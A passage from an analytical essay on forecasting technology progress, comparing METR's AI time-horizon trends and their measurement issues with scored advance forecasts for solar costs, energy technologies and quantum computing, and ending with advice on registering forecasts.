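| Measured | 5.3 hours | up to 27 hours |

The 2025 measurement is for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range of 2.8 to 12 hours, so the long-run trend was too slow within eight months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, gives the 2026 figure and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The short window clearly gave the more accurate forecast. A forecaster who averaged the two forecasts on a log scale, to hedge against an uncertain break in the trend, would have expected 15 hours.

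That doesn't mean short windows are generally better for AI. Relying on one would have failed in 2024, and could fail again if the recent speed has a temporary cause. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written after the task set was revised, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep doing so once it made up a large share of their computing costs. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown from that pace.

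Estimates made during 2025 were between the two rates. In August, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and judged progress to be somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

### When the measuring stick changes

The later METR figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because METR changed the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the revised tasks, so the November update used new, harder ones. A forecaster who extends a trend beyond what the hardest tasks can measure is partly forecasting how a future set of tasks will measure the models. METR also does not test every leading model, so a record-setting model may be missing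 from the data only because it was not tested.

Revisions also change the estimates for earlier models. With the new tasks, METR lowered its time horizon estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56 to 60 minutes. The doubling time between the two models falls from 6.9 to 5.7 months. A hindcast from March 2025 that used the revised values would show an acceleration that the figures published at the time did not.

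The trend is more robust to some other choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether stronger experts had attempted the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

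A more basic objection applies to any claim of acceleration. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such claims need a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. Stretching the upper part of a scale leaves the order of the models unchanged but can turn steady progress into accelerating progress. This is a serious problem for a statement like "capability growth doubled", but it matters less for a forecast of a named benchmark or of METR's time horizon, because the forecast can be compared with a defined number.

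An accurate forecast of the task lengths METR measures may still be a poor guide to what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times as long as the reported ones.

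### Progress against the trends in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the method of Ho and colleagues to continuously updated data, on a different numerical scale. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic's progress on this index has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as it was before. It also reports METR's conclusion that capabilities in general were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If the estimate is right, a forecaster who in 2025 adopted the faster rate that followed the April 2024 break would again have forecast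 too little progress.

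## Comparing hindcasts with forecasts made in advance

Forecasts of AI capability can be checked within a year or two, but cost forecasts often take a decade. A few published forecasts backed by hold-out tests have now reached their target years, and their outcomes show how well the methods worked after publication.

### The price of solar modules

Farmer and Lafond published a forecast for solar modules alongside their hindcasts on 53 technologies. They started from the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt. The 33 yearly changes up to then gave a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, and they took the correlation parameter $\theta = 0.63$ from the pooled hindcast errors. For 2024, eleven years ahead, the central forecast in 2013 dollars is

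$$0.82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 11} = 0.27$$

The standard deviation of the log price at that horizon is 0.77, so the 95 per cent range runs from $0.06 to $1.24.

Where the outcome falls in that range depends on the price source. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) is an inflation-adjusted series that, from 2010 onward, uses benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe. Volewica's *PV panel prices just keep on sliding* (2026), a blog post based on Our World in Data's figures, puts the 2024 price at 0.2 per cent of the 1975 price. In today's money, a watt cost well over $100 in 1975, which implies roughly $0.25 in 2024. Human Progress, citing an industry report, gives a much lower price of about $0.09 at the end of 2025, up about a cent in a year. The table converts these prices to 2013 dollars using the general US inflation rate.

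| Price series | Price at the time | In 2013 dollars | Central forecast | Position in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European benchmark, 2024 | about $0.25 | $0.19 | $0.27 | about the 30th percentile |
| Industry report, end of 2024 | $0.08 | $0.06 | $0.27 | between the 2nd and 3rd percentiles |
| Industry report, end of 2025 | $0.09 | $0.07 | $0.25 | about the 5th percentile |

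The forecast was good when judged against the European prices. The outcome at the end of 2024 was almost exactly at the bottom of the 95 per cent range when judged by the industry report's prices. Neither series continues the original data exactly, because Farmer and Lafond took their prices from market-research firms.

In both series, modules became cheaper than the central forecast, and a third figure supports this. Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* cites the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) for a 75 per cent fall in the global average price since 2017, whereas a drift of −0.10 would have produced a fall of 55 to 60 per cent. Part of the recent fall may be temporary, since Human Progress attributes the steep drops of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition.

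The drift forecast easily beat "no change". On the European prices, its log error for 2024 was about −0.4, against −1.5 for a forecast that the price would stay at $0.82. The forecast range is harder to judge. Its top is about twenty times its bottom, so one outcome inside it is little evidence of whether the width was right.

Farmer and Lafond also gave a probability of about 5 per cent that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. That forecast cannot be checked until 2030, but even on the European prices, modules would have to more than quadruple in price to exceed their 2013 level.

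### Solar electricity and solar's share of supply

After comparing forecasting rules on 62 technologies, Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of electricity from household solar systems. They fitted an exponential trend to data from 1977 to 2009 and forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11 cents). These ranges show the expected size of the error and are not confidence limits, so outcomes should fall outside them fairly often even if the method works as well as it did in the hindcasts.

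The 2020 forecast is hard to score because there is no single worldwide cost of household solar electricity to compare it with. As Farmer and Lafond point out, the full cost depends on sunshine, interest rates and local installation costs. Larger systems allow a rough check, since Nagy and colleagues put the cost of electricity from these systems at about two-thirds of the household cost. Their trend gives about 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for households in 2025, or about 2.3 cents for large systems. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports IRENA's average for that year as 4.4 cents. If the forecast was in dollars of about 2009, adjusting for inflation lowers the actual figure to about 3 cents, roughly 30 per cent above the forecast.

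That is a small error for a forecast 16 years ahead, though the conversion from household to large systems could easily be off by as much. The error also has the opposite sign from the one in the module forecast. One likely reason is that balance-of-system costs were falling more slowly than module prices, as Farmer and Lafond had already noted.

Farmer and Lafond's article also contains a forecast that they did not test on held-out data. They extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20 per cent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and that they had no good error estimates for the extrapolation. The Oxford Martin School's public announcement repeated the 20 per cent figure without either warning.

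This forecast will miss by a wide margin. According to Volewica, solar supplied 3.2 per cent of the world's electricity in 2020 and 8.7 per cent in 2025, so its share grew by about 22 per cent a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to 13 per cent of electricity, and electricity is only part of the world's energy use.

Farmer and Lafond contrasted their extrapolation with a scenario that the International Energy Agency had described as having high use of renewables, in which solar panels would generate 16 per cent of electricity in 2050. At the recent growth rate, solar would pass that level in about 2028. The extrapolation was much too fast, and the agency's scenario was probably much too slow. Testing a method on costs evidently gives little assurance that it will work for production.

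### Experts and models on six energy technologies

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) scored forecasts for several technologies against costs in 2019 in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for probabilities in a structured survey, with four models that forecast cost from time or from the amount of a technology installed. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

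The models' median forecasts were closer to the observed cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the observed cost much more often. The median forecasts from both experts and models were above the observed cost for five of the six technologies, so both mostly underestimated progress.

In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC, the researchers caution that six technologies and a horizon of at most ten years cannot show that models are better in most cases. Even if models and experts were equally good, models would come closer for at least five of six independent technologies 11 per cent of the time. These six are not independent, since they include two kinds of wind power and two kinds of electrolysis cell.

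The comparison also sets forecasts made in advance against hindcasts. The experts in the researchers' database were surveyed from 2007 to 2016, before the outcome was known, while the model forecasts were produced afterwards. Anyone choosing in 2020 which models to test already knew that trend extrapolation had worked well for solar power. This probably gave the models only a modest advantage over the experts, because Wright's law and the exponential trend are old and simple methods.

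Meng and colleagues think that policies, markets and social forces changed the whole energy sector and made costs fall faster than before. Such a change would make forecasts for many technologies wrong in the same direction at once. In Farmer and Lafond's pooled hindcasts, costs at long horizons tended to end up slightly above the forecasts, which gave no reason to expect costs to fall faster than forecast.

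Such a change can quickly make a forecast wrong, as it did with wind power. In 2015, researchers surveyed experts on the future cost of wind energy, and within about five years costs had fallen far more than the experts predicted. *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*, by Beiter, Wiser and colleagues, reports a follow-up survey whose forecasts of 2050 costs were 50 per cent lower than those made in 2015.

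A model based on past trends would probably have missed the fall too. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that each doubling of onshore wind capacity in those five years cut costs by 35 to 46 per cent, two to four times the long-run rate.

Forecasts sometimes overestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, note that forecasters have underestimated progress in renewables but overestimated it in nuclear energy and in bioenergy with carbon capture. They report that data-based models did better than expert elicitation in the first comparisons, and call for tests on more technologies.

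### A forecast for quantum computers

*Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) forecasts a milestone instead of a cost. Physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors. Error correction combines many of them into one more reliable logical qubit, and fault-tolerant computing keeps such errors under control. Sevilla and Riedel estimated a probability below 5 per cent that a proof of concept of fault-tolerant computing would exist before 2026 in machines built from superconducting circuits.

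They measured progress with an index that converts a machine's physical qubits into "generalized logical qubits":

$$N_L = N_P\left[4\,\frac{\log\left(\sqrt{10}\,p_P/p_L\right)}{\log\left(p_{th}/p_P\right)} + 1\right]^{-2}$$

$N_P$ is the number of physical qubits, and $p_P$ is the error rate of a two-qubit operation. $p_{th}$, the error rate below which error correction starts to help, is about 0.01. $p_L$ is the error rate required of the logical qubit, which they set at $10^{-18}$. The milestone is $N_L = 1$. They fitted separate exponential trends to the record-setting qubit counts and error rates, then combined the two. The median date for reaching the milestone was early 2030, with a 90 per cent range from early 2026 to early 2033.

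The hold-out evidence was a small rolling-origin test. The model was fitted separately to data up to 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2018, and each fit was used to forecast the record for every later year up to 2019. The paper reports that one of the ten outcomes fell outside its 90 per cent range, which is the expected rate. But the ten forecasts cover only four target years, and the record did not change between 2017 and 2018, so there were only three different outcomes.

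Some of the ranges were also very wide. The forecast for 2019 from data up to 2015 ran from 0.0000004 to 0.16 generalized logical qubits, a factor of about 400,000. The highest value in the test was 0.006, so the milestone was more than a hundred times higher than any value tested.

Whether the event happened before 2026 depends on whether one uses the milestone's name or its formula. In December 2024 Google announced that errors on Willow, a 105-qubit superconducting chip, became rarer as it used more physical qubits for each logical one. Many people would call that a proof of concept for error correction, which is Sevilla and Riedel's own phrase for the milestone. But with Willow's two-qubit error rate of about 0.3 per cent, the formula gives an index of only about 0.006. Reaching 1 would take about 4,000 physical qubits with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and no superconducting machine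 came close to that by the end of 2025.

By the formula, the event did not happen, an outcome to which Sevilla and Riedel had given a probability of at least 0.95. This is weak support for the method, because a forecaster who gave the event an even chance would have given that outcome a probability of 0.5, so the result favours Sevilla and Riedel by a factor of only about two.

It is also unclear which of the article's forecasts to score. The abstract gives a probability of less than 5 per cent for the period before 2026, while the conclusion gives the same figure for the period before 2024. Sevilla and Riedel say that the model's probabilities do not exactly match their own beliefs, and they show that fitting only data from 2014 onward gives much earlier dates. None of this changes the result under the formula, but an early breakthrough could have made one version of the forecast right and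 another wrong.

### What advance forecasts add and what they lack

An advance forecast rules out look-ahead in the data, the settings and the choice of technologies. It also prevents the forecaster from trying several methods and publishing the one that matched the outcome, but only if every forecast is counted. Trend extrapolation will look better to someone who remembers only Farmer and Lafond's module forecast than to someone who also remembers the 20 per cent figure.

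Forecasts made in advance are still subject to some selection, because forecasters choose which technologies to write about. Solar modules already had a long record of falling prices when Farmer and Lafond picked them as their example. A published forecast can also influence its own outcome, for instance if a prediction of cheap solar power attracts investment.

The main weakness of forecasts made in advance is the small number of cases. Ruling out 80 per cent coverage requires 14 independent outcomes, and a single technology would need 140 years to supply them from ten-year forecasts that do not overlap. Fourteen unrelated technologies could supply them in ten years, but technologies are seldom unrelated, as the energy forecasts showed. Forecasters may also have replaced the method by the time the outcomes are known.

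Researchers can shorten the wait by testing a published method on the years since its publication. Farmer and Lafond fixed their formula and its correlation parameter in 2015, so anyone could now apply both, unchanged, to later data for the technologies among their 53 whose records continue. Farmer and Lafond could not have tuned the method to those years. The researchers running the test would still know the outcomes, so they should include every record that continues and report all the results.

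Publishing forecasts for one, three, five and ten years ahead also helps, because the forecaster gets some evidence within a year. However, a slow change in the rate of improvement is hard to detect from errors at the short horizons.

### Registering a forecast

Registering a forecast means depositing a dated record of it that nobody can alter before the outcome is known. The record should let others reproduce and score the forecast without the author's help. The table shows such a record for the invented cost series, made at the end of year 12.

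| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | A saved copy of the twelve yearly log costs, with the source and date of access |
| Method and code | Random walk with drift, fitted to all eleven yearly changes, with $\theta = 0.63$; a saved copy of the program |
| Forecast for year 15 | Log cost of −1.32, or 27 per cent of the year 1 cost |
| 95 per cent range | −1.58 to −1.06, from a Student distribution with ten degrees of freedom |
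| Baseline | "No change", −1.04 |
| What counts as the outcome | Average cost in year 15 as first published by the same source, adjusted for inflation to year 1 prices |
| Scoring rule | Continuous ranked probability score for the full distribution, and absolute log error for the central forecast |
| Dates | Registered at the end of year 12; scored when the source publishes year 15 |

The entry for the outcome needs the most care. The solar module outcome fell near either the 30th or the 3rd percentile of the forecast because the forecast didn't specify which later prices to use. The record should therefore name the source, a second source in case the first stops publishing, and the inflation index. For a milestone, it should state the exact threshold and who will judge whether a machine has reached it.

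Sevilla and Riedel came close to a full registration. They stopped adding data in the first half of 2020, published the data and code, and gave probabilities with dates. However, they linked to an online spreadsheet and notebook, which the owners can usually edit. A public archive that dates and locks each version is safer. A forecaster who cannot publish the data can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if the file did. If the method uses random numbers, as Sevilla and Riedel's did when it resampled the data 1,000 times, the record should also include the random seed.

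A forecaster who registers several versions should name one as the main forecast. Any later update based on new data should be a separate, dated entry, and the original should still be scored.
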